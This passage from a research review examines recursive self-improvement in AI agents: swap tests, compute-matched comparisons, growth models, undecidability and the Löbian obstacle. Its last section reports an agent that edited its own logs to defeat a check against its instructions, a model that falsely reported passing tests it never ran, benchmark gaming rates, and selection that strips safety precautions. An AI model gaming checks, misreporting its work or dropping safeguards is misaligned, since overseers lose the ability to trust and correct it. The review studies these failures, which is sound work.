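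The held-out tests are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tried the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. On all four, AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ and at least matched AIDE_human. The earlier evolved agent, AIDE₄₇, beat AIDE₈₅ on two of them, so the improvement was not steady.

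Some of the changes have an obvious purpose. AIDE₀ always refined its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into each prompt. AIDE₈₅ spreads its attempts over five strategies and reads short summaries instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Other changes have no effect. For example, AIDE₈₅ has a rule meant to stop it from picking a solution with a lucky score, but the rule never altered the choice when the researchers replayed the held-out runs.

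All of this supports a product claim. AIDE_human did the rewriting throughout the main run, so the improver never changed. To find out whether an evolved agent could do that job better, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, which is a swap test:

- **Starting point.** Every run began with AIDE₄₇ as the research agent to be rewritten. It was the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run.
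- **Improvers.** AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in one group of runs, and AIDE_human did it in the other.
- **Size.** Each group had three runs of 50 steps.
- **Measure.** The researchers compared the best grade in each run, using the same tasks that guided the search.

The runs ended with average grades of 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for AIDE_human. AIDE₄₇ came near its final level after about 20 steps, and AIDE_human after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse at the job, and say that enough further runs to reach a conclusion would cost too much.

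Three runs per group could hardly have settled the question. Even if all three runs with AIDE₄₇ had beaten all three with AIDE_human, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The tasks may also have left too little room for a difference to appear, since both groups finished close to the main run's 0.778. Some of the faster start could be luck in the grades, because the researchers did not test the final agents on other benchmarks.

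The test compared AIDE₄₇ with AIDE_human, a strong, human-built agent that is not its ancestor. It was designed to show whether the evolved agent should replace the existing improver, which is the practical question for Weco. Comparing AIDE₄₇ with AIDE₀ would have tested whether evolution had made the lineage better at improving agents, and a difference there might have been easier to detect.

### How often researchers run the test

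Of the 90 studies in the census, 26 claimed a better improver. An independent coder sorted them by the comparison each one reported:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Same starting system, but no stated match in budget | 3 |
| Whole runs with a changing and a frozen improver | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Twenty-three of the 26 made a related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test at a matched budget. MetaSkill-Evolve is in the third row because it compared runs with and without rewrites of the meta-skill. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is in the fourth row because its comparison froze the evaluator, not the improver.

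The four swap tests come from STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia (a system that learns to draw) and MASS (in which a model trained for one generation designs workflows for other agents). The later improver did better in the last three. In STOP, whether it did better depended on the model.

This is not a success rate for improvers, because researchers whose tests fail have less reason to claim a better improver, so a count of those who do claim one will contain mostly favourable results. AIDE² also ran a matched swap test, but it isn't among the 26 because its developers did not claim a better improver.

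The studies had stronger evidence for their product claims. Of the 90, 54 tested the final system on tasks not used in any selection. Only 20 repeated the full run at least twice and tested the results, even though the gain in a single run may come from one lucky edit.

The AI assistant that helped classify the studies made many errors. When a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, the two disagreed on 177 of 900 decisions. A third reader, who did not know which answer was whose, sided with the person in 174 of those cases. The assistant was therefore right on about 81% of the decisions in the sample.

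The errors seem to make the field look better than it is. In the human-checked part of the sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems had a fully held-out test, compared with 60% in the whole census, and 14% had repeated runs with tested results, compared with 22%.

The figures on improvers are more reliable, because the independent coder examined every study known to claim a better improver or to report a relevant comparison. Even so, this coder and the earlier classification agreed on the type of comparison in only 81% of cases, and on whether there was a full, partial or no comparison in 72%. Many disagreements were about whether a paper had stated that the budgets matched. The top row contains only four studies, so a few different decisions would change the share considerably. The search found only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and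 it ended on 17 October 2026, before the revision of *Hyperagents*.

Robotics has a similar gap. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots and other systems that learn by acting in the physical world. Some of these systems change their improver's knowledge or tools, but none of the studies it covers isolated a gain from recursion.

Luo and colleagues also set a higher standard than a single swap test. They call self-improvement recursive only if the improved improver helps to produce its own next improvement, and they propose a two-round experiment to check this. Like imp@k, an ordinary swap test doesn't show whether the better improver is also better at revising improvers. To test that, researchers could have both improvers revise the same third improver and then run a swap test on the two revisions.

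### Comparisons at equal compute

A system that rewrites scaffolds uses a lot of computing power, which could instead be used to attempt each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses of the same budget in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, allowing each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For the scaffold method, they used an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering, which revises one shared scaffold after each round of attempts.

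The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved with three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). In the first column, the agents could not see any test results and had to submit one answer. In the second, they could use the tests, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

| Use of the budget | No tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
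| One attempt, revised four times | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Shared scaffold, revised between rounds | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Separate scaffold for each task, revised between attempts | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the original scaffold solved about 68% of tasks. Without tests, evolving a shared scaffold did slightly worse than this, and making five attempts did better. With tests, both ways of revising the scaffold still did worse than revising the answer. Results varied by model, and Opus 4.6's best score without tests, 76.0%, came from revising a scaffold for each task.

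Wang and colleagues also report that the evolved shared scaffold solved 69.7% of the tasks in a single attempt when tests had guided its evolution. The 82.0% for five separate attempts is higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the higher one relied on tests to pick out the successful attempts. People who use an agent on new work seldom have such tests.

Unlike extra attempts, a scaffold can be reused on other tasks. Wang and colleagues checked whether this helps by evolving scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, choosing among them with another 10 and testing the result on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution, so the gains did not carry over for this method and benchmark.

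The result is narrow because the search had only five rounds, compared with 80 or more in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its improver was fixed. Wang and colleagues also suggest that scaffolds matter little on Terminal-Bench, where a model needs only a command line and a basic prompt for most of the tasks it can solve. The Mendel Gödel Machine's evolved agent, by contrast, did improve on unseen benchmarks.

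Long games gave the opposite result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same change. On games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, revising the scaffold raised the average score by 13% for one model and 9% for another within a 12-hour limit.

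In these games, the agent can build tools for the world it is in, such as one that shows what changed between two screens. The gains come from adapting to a single game, so they are not evidence that a scaffold transfers. The limit on ARC-AGI-3 was also on actions, not tokens, so the version with an editable scaffold could use more computing power per action.

Comparing totals still doesn't reveal why a particular scaffold scores higher. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain into three parts. They run the original scaffold with as much computing power as the evolved one uses, and they run the evolved scaffold after removing any shortcuts that work only on the benchmark. If *S* is the score on the tasks used in the search, then

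$$\begin{aligned}
\text{extra compute} &= S(\text{original, more compute}) - S(\text{original})\\
\text{overfitting} &= S(\text{evolved}) - S(\text{evolved, no shortcuts})\\
\text{remainder} &= S(\text{evolved, no shortcuts}) - S(\text{original, more compute})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the original scaffold scores 40% and the evolved one 70%, but the original reaches 48% with more compute and the evolved one drops to 55% without its shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, 8 points come from extra compute, 15 from overfitting and the other 7 from everything else, including any real improvements in design.

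Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold-rewriting system, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 cases. In the most extreme cases, on the household tasks of ALFWorld, the evolved scaffold had become a fixed program that solved every task without calling the model.

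These averages depend on the choice of benchmarks, and two of the four were easy to exploit. On SWE-bench, most of the gain usually remained after both deductions, but that remainder may include gains from undetected shortcuts. In two of the SWE-bench cases where the entire gain remained, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

A swap test needs to give every improver the same budget for its search and every successor the same budget to run. Without the second condition, an improver could win just by learning to build agents that make more calls to the model. AIDE² meets the second condition by fixing a dollar budget for each task.

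## Whether gains accelerate and how far they can be predicted

If better improvers build still better ones, each round of changes should help more than the last. Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect this pattern. They cannot exceed 100%, so gains in score must eventually shrink however good the improver becomes.

### A simple model with a ceiling

Suppose an agent starts 50 points short of a perfect score, and each round closes some fraction of the gap that remains. If *gₙ* is the gap before round *n* and *fₙ* the fraction closed, the gain is *fₙgₙ* and the next gap is

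$$g_{n+1} = (1-f_n)\,g_n$$

The fraction stands for the improver's skill. The table compares an improver that always closes 10% of the gap with one that starts at 10% and gets 20% better every round.

| Round | Gain at a constant 10% | Growing fraction | Gain with the growing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 12.0% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 14.4% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 17.3% | 5.9 |
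| 5 | 3.3 | 20.7% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 24.9% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 29.9% | 5.0 |

The constant improver's gains shrink from the start, although it never gets worse. The other improver's gains rise until round 4 and then fall, although its skill is still growing by 20% a round. If skill grows by a proportion *a* each round, the next gain is larger than the present one only while

$$(1+a)(1-f_n) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad f_n < \frac{a}{1+a}$$

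With *a* at 20%, gains start to fall once the improver closes more than a sixth of the gap in a round. The improver can therefore still be getting better while the score flattens.

Dividing each gain by the gap that remained to the maximum score corrects for the ceiling, but only if the remaining tasks are as hard as the ones already solved. They are usually harder, so this correction tends to underrate later improvers.

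Noise is a bigger problem. Measuring acceleration takes three scores, because it means comparing the gain from the first to the second with the gain from the second to the third. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation *σ*, the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of √6 *σ*, or about 2.4*σ*. On a 60-task test, with agents that solve about half the tasks, that is about 16 points. The largest rise in the table from one gain to the next is 0.4 points. Larger tests and repeated runs reduce the noise, but detecting acceleration takes far more data than detecting improvement.

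### Growth without a ceiling

Other models measure something that has no fixed maximum, such as how much research a given stock of computers can do. In one such model, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI systems do all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same hardware do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

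A toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so the growth rate falls toward zero. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. If this pattern continues forever, the doubling times add up to 8 months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress.

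A single number, *r*, captures the difference. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. One doubling of software then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

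Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, more if it is below 1, and the same if it is exactly 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to bring *r* down eventually, but they don't know how far away those limits are. Software can still improve a lot for a while when *r* is below 1. At 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they say is in the same range as the yearly progress of the leading AI systems at the time, including gains from hardware.

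Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* was probably above 1, because AI software had been improving faster than research effort had been growing. That estimate comes from years when people did the research. The model also leaves out two possible bottlenecks, the computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new model. They discuss both bottlenecks and think researchers could plausibly work around them.

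### How close AI research is to the threshold

AI does only part of AI research today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the condition to this case. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. In their model, that requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

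The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it plays the same role as *r*. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Eth and Davidson's model is the special case in which doubling software doubles research effort, so the last two factors multiply to 1.

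Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at about 6.5, using a capability scale from the research group Epoch AI. For the product to exceed 1, the second factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on Epoch's scale has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. That makes the product about 0.6, below the threshold.

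This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the first factor would be 2.1 and the product about 1.2, which is above the threshold. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the first factor unless efficiency growth is speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough.

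Even an acceleration that passes the threshold may be short. Suppose a system needs two processes whose computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where *A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the two processes and *A* is the efficiency of the whole. If both start equal and AI can improve only the second, then even an infinite improvement in *A₂* merely doubles *A*. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A system that rewrites only its scaffold is open to this, because the frozen model and the cost of each test stay as they were.

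Their model also reproduces the effect of a bounded score. If AI capabilities have a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not. Acceleration can also be narrow, improving the abilities that help with AI research more than others.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold for self-amplifying progress as the point where an improvement in research ability adds more to later research than rising difficulty takes away. Progress can cross this threshold at any level of intelligence. The model also includes the delay between making an improvement and using it.

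### Plateaus and compounding in self-modifying agents

Runs of self-modifying agents have so far levelled off. Zhang and colleagues report in Hyperagents that improvement plateaued within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and fixed evaluator may be responsible, and say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Another experiment tested whether improvements from one run would help the next. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design started a new run on grading mathematics solutions, with an improver that could keep changing. After 200 iterations, the median score was 0.640 (95% interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that began with the original crude agent. The difference was not significant.

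This lead is much smaller than the one in the earlier test with frozen improvers, where the median gain was 0.630 for the transferred agents and zero for the original ones. Once the original improver could rewrite itself, it evidently developed most of the abilities the transferred one started with. Transfer saved time, but the early lead did not grow as it would have if the gains had compounded strongly. The runs still had room to improve, since a run that started from a human-designed grader reached 0.700 on the same test tasks.

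MetaRSI, Tan and colleagues' system, which also trains its model's weights, gives better evidence of a lasting advantage. After five terms, the branch that kept updating its improver was 5.5 points ahead of the branch that did not. The lead grew by 2.3 points in the second term and averaged about 1.1 points of growth a term over the next three, with no sign of speeding up. AIDE²'s ignition test, which compared an evolved improver with a human-built one, was inconclusive.

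### RSI-Env: gains in one place, losses in another

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) describes an environment in which an agent may have to decide for itself what to improve, whereas a fixed benchmark specifies this. The agent starts as the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a minimal scaffold, and it can edit the scaffold, train the model or do both. Each run has up to ten rounds of three hours. When the agent submits a new version of itself, a controller outside its reach checks only that the version runs. The new version then continues the work, with access to the notes and experiments of earlier versions.

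In four of these runs, the agent improved itself without a target benchmark. The goal was open-ended in one run and a broad area in the other three. The table shows the final scores as percentages.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
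| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

Each of the three directed runs improved on at least one benchmark in its own area, but across the whole table, eight scores rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. The agent had instructions to avoid losing existing abilities, but the set-up did not reject versions that had lost some.

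Qu and colleagues present the knowledge run as their example of sustained recursive improvement. The agent first rewrote its scaffold, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. An updated agent therefore made the next improvement, but this happened only once in nearly 28 hours, and the score on GPQA Diamond fell by 12 points in the same run.

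These three scores also show how little a short series can reveal about acceleration. The first update removed 3 of the 18 points that separated the agent from a perfect score, or 17%, and the second removed 3 of the remaining 15, or 20%. This rise is weak evidence that the agent became better at improving itself, because the two fractions would have been about equal if the middle score had been 85.3% instead of 85.0%, a difference of one or two questions out of 500. The two updates also changed different things, one the scaffold and the other the model.

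Qu and colleagues then had two fixed outside models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting agent. These much stronger models did not do consistently better than the self-improving agent. On the knowledge goal, for example, the agents they produced scored 86.6% and 82.0% on SimpleQA. Effort may explain part of this, because GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after little more than an hour in each of these runs and GPT-6 Astra after four to seven hours, while the self-improving agent used at least 24 of its 30 hours.

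Naming the benchmark and letting the agent request scores on it did not reliably help either. The self-improving agent reached 18.0% on Terminal-Bench this way, its best result there, but fell to 65.6% on SimpleQA, 16 points below its starting score. Each configuration was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Evidence from AI research more broadly

Successive AI models are quickly getting better at parts of AI research. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research tasks to AI models and to 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This growth is fast, but it is not acceleration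 in Eth and Davidson's terms because the doubling time is constant. People and growing amounts of hardware also helped produce each new model, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

AI models have been less successful at inventing new methods. In the same month, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

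Some forecasters nevertheless expect the remaining gap to close soon. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the most aggressive of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. Since these forecasts moved so far in one update, they could easily move again in either direction.

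### What variation between runs leaves predictable

Two runs with the same starting agent, model and budget can end with very different scores. The language model that writes the edits samples its output at random, the outer loop draws parents at random, and a lucky early improvement affects every agent descended from it. In Hyperagents, scores on mathematics grading had a 95% interval of 0.510 to 0.680 across runs that began with the same crude agent.

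The range of results from five runs is a weak guide to the next one. If six runs are independent and identically set up, each is equally likely to score highest or lowest, so the sixth has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. For a 90% chance that the next run falls inside the range, researchers would need 19 earlier runs. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, so 19 would cost more than $400,000.

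This rules out a precise forecast of one run from a handful of others, but not a forecast of the average. If single runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of only 2. Some details are predictable too. When Zhang and colleagues let agents write their own rule for choosing parents, the agents in every run arrived at a form of the same standard method.

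Any forecast of these gains assumes that conditions stay the same. An average over runs of 100 iterations is weak evidence about iteration 1,000, by which time the tasks may no longer separate good agents from bad ones. Growth models have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues point out that acceleration at one moment does not imply acceleration later, because the strengths of the feedback loops can change.

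### Unpredictability as part of open-endedness

More data would narrow the uncertainty about averages, but some unpredictability is permanent under one widely used definition of open-endedness. Papers on self-modifying agents often use the word loosely to mean a search that keeps many lines of development going. Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues define it formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024).

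They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, which could be designs, proofs or agents. At time *t*, the observer uses everything produced so far to predict the artefact that will appear at a later time *T*. Let *ℓ(t, T)* be the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Novel:}\quad & E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)] \ \text{ for some } T' > T\\
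\text{Learnable:}\quad & E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)] \ \text{ for some } t' \text{ between } t \text{ and } T
\end{aligned}$$

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, some later artefact will always be harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means that watching for longer makes a given future artefact easier to predict. A clock isn't novel, because an observer who has seen one full cycle can predict the rest. A machine that prints random digits isn't learnable, because earlier digits don't help predict later ones. A field of research can be both, since last year's papers help a reader anticipate next year's but not those of the next century.

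By this definition, if a system is open-ended for an observer, that observer cannot forecast everything it will produce equally well from the start. But because the system is learnable, forecasts improve as the observer sees more, so an observer who keeps updating can still predict the near future. The definition also concerns particular artefacts, so an observer may be unable to predict the next agent's code and still predict its score to within a few points.

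Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, since one who knows more may find the same output predictable. The definition also covers an endless series of outputs, so no finite run can prove that a system meets it. A plateau on fixed tasks gives some reason to doubt that the system is open-ended.

### What no general procedure can decide

Computability theory also limits prediction, even for an observer with unlimited time who can read all of an agent's code. Moser and colleagues used their spoiler program to show that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive a similar limit from Rice's theorem, which dates from the 1950s. Suppose a performance standard depends only on what a program computes, and some programs meet it while others don't. Then no program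 can decide for every possible successor whether it meets the standard. A program that could do this could also determine whether any given program ever finishes running, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This rules out a perfect, fully general predictor of improvement. It leaves three things possible in practice:

- **Testing within a time limit.** Whether a child solves 30 of 60 tasks in an hour each is a decidable question, because the outer loop can run the child and count.
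- **Prediction that is usually right.** The theorem says nothing against a predictor that is correct about 95% of the children a system really produces.
- **Proof about restricted programs.** The impossibility concerns all programs at once, and people can often prove what a particular program or family of programs will do.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows for one learning problem when an agent can safely do without its teacher. The agent learns a yes-or-no rule by asking the teacher for the right answer on inputs it chooses. Suppose the rule depends on the last three binary digits of a number, and gives 1 if a particular subset of those digits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule based on the last two digits fits these answers,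 but so does a rule based only on the third digit from the end, and the two rules disagree about the number 1. If the agent had asked about 1, 2 and 4 instead, the three answers would have determined the rule for every number.

That guarantee depends on knowing the family of possible rules in advance. Lu proves that no general method can take arbitrary programs and work out which questions would tell them apart, even when there are only two. This is because the two programs may compute the same thing, in which case a search for an input on which they differ never ends. Lu adds that these results do not limit how much agents can improve in practice.

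In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil proved a related theorem about evolution in systems that follow computable rules. If a system's behaviour is decidable, there is an absolute limit on how far its complexity can grow in a stable way. A system with open-ended evolution in their strong sense must therefore be undecidable, and no general shortcut can answer every question about its future. An observer can still simulate it step by step as far as computing resources allow. The theorem also concerns growth without end, while a run of 100 iterations with a frozen model and a fixed budget is finite.

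### The Löbian obstacle

The remaining limit is about trust. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't foresee every action its successor will take, especially if the successor is more capable. To approve it, the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. For any statement *φ*, such as "this action is safe", *T* has to prove

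$$\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

where □ means "*T* proves that". The formula says that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true.

Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. It states that if *T* proves the formula for some *φ*, then *T* also proves *φ*. An agent that could prove the guarantee for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent agent can prove the guarantee only for statements it can already prove, so it gains nothing from trusting its successor. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Gödel machine, which also needs a proof before it rewrites itself, can have the same problem when a rewrite would replace its proof searcher.

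An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor with weaker axioms. If the agent has an extra axiom stating that the successor's axioms are sound, it can prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. The successor lacks that axiom, so it can only approve a successor with still weaker axioms. If the first agent has ten such axioms, each stating that the axioms one level below are sound, only ten successors in a row can be approved this way.

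Proofs about limited changes also avoid the problem. An agent may be able to prove that a new version makes exactly the same decisions as the old one, only faster. The new version is then as trustworthy as the old one, and the agent doesn't have to prove that either is trustworthy. Agents can also check a successor's decisions one at a time, but that gives up much of the advantage of a more capable successor.

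The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies to certainty from proof, which current self-modifying agents don't seek. Their outer loops keep a successor because it passed tests, and the theorem doesn't weaken a high pass rate as a reason to trust a program. The theorem does mean that more powerful proof tools won't let such agents stop testing entirely. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a rewritten editing tool never changes a line it was not told to change, but it can't give an agent a general proof that an equally strong successor's conclusions will all be true.

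## How selection can favour gaming and unsafe behaviour

An outer loop that keeps agents because they pass tests will also keep agents that pass without doing the work. The agents don't have to intend this, since a careless edit that raises the score can spread in the same way as a calculated one.

### From a higher score to a whole lineage

Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its real skill *T* and the points it gains by gaming the test, *G*. If the two vary independently among the children and follow normal distributions, choosing the children with the highest scores raises both. The share of the expected gain that comes from gaming is

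$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

If the standard deviation among the children is 4 points for real skill and 3 points for gaming, gaming accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the gain. Once the agents have made most of the real improvements available, the standard deviation of real skill may fall to 1 point while that of gaming stays at 3. Gaming then accounts for 90% of the gain, although the loopholes are no larger.

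Moser and colleagues show that the limit they proved for automatic gates also applies when a search for better versions replaces proofs, if whatever proposes the changes can adapt to the evaluator. An improver that reads test results and edits code in response can adapt in this way.

Children inherit the code that earned the score, including any loophole it uses. A flaw in the task agent stays in the lineage until an edit removes it. A flaw in the improver can do more damage, because the improver also writes the later edits. For example, an improver that treats any rise in the visible score as a success may write another child that games the test after someone repairs the first. Unless an edit corrects the improver, the flaw can reach every descendant, as well as any other branch of the archive that borrows from the affected one.

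*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a similar spread in agents that keep written lessons from past tasks, where one wrong lesson can affect many later decisions. The resulting failures occurred mostly in a few runs, so average performance could rise while some agents got much worse.

Scores based on descendants also reward traits that have no effect on the parent's own score. Suppose agents E and F have equal scores, but F's improver tends to write children that exploit a loophole. Each of F's children gains three passes this way.

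| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Clade score | Clade score without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4 of 10 | 5 and 5 | 14 of 30 (47%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| F | 4 of 10 | 7 and 8 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Ranking agents by their own scores gives no reason to select F. Ranking them by clade scores or average gain per child favours F, although F is the worse improver. F has never used the loophole itself, so a reviewer who watched it solve tasks would find nothing wrong. Scoring agents by their descendants can also help, because a flaw that makes later generations fail their tests lowers the ancestor's score. Whether it helps or harms depends on whether the evaluator can detect the flaw.

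Selection can also remove precautions. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting files will finish fewer tasks within a time limit. If the benchmark never penalises a wrongly deleted file, versions that don't ask will score higher. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sums this up as "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". It calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would compound to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations.

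That calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share and none recovers any. Current lineages are also much shorter. In Weng and colleagues' run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent had nine ancestors, and nine losses of 1% add up to about 9%.

### An agent that defeated a check

Zhang and colleagues encountered gaming when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to repair a fault in its own agents. When given very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

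The researchers gave each agent three SWE-bench tasks and scored it from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this fault. An automatic check searched the agent's logs for invented tool use, and an agent could score above 1 on a task only if the check found none.

In the 150-iteration run, Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, by partly fixing the fault. Its ancestors had improved the way they recorded tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the fault. Its last edit changed the agent's own records so that the check no longer worked, despite an instruction to leave that part alone.

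Zhang and colleagues identified the edit responsible and printed it in the paper, but they don't explain what first made them suspicious. The score could not have revealed the problem, because agent 114 scored higher than the agent that had made real progress. The edit looks like a routine tidying of the logs, so it may not have been an attempt to cheat, but the loop would have given it the same score either way.

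The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, which reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The paper does not report how often gaming occurred with the code hidden or visible.

### How common gaming is

*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents that repeatedly rewrite a program, though not their own code. An early version covered thousands of attempts by three leading models in five agent set-ups. The agents could see their scores on one set of tests but not on a second, hidden set. When the task was to speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without any gain on the hidden tests. For general algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate exploitation.

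AI judges create other ways to game an evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop in which one edit raised an agent's score through wording alone, while the agent's precision at finding defects stayed the same. In some early runs, agents also found saved answers in their workspace. The developers noticed because those agents passed a test case that no honest agent could pass.

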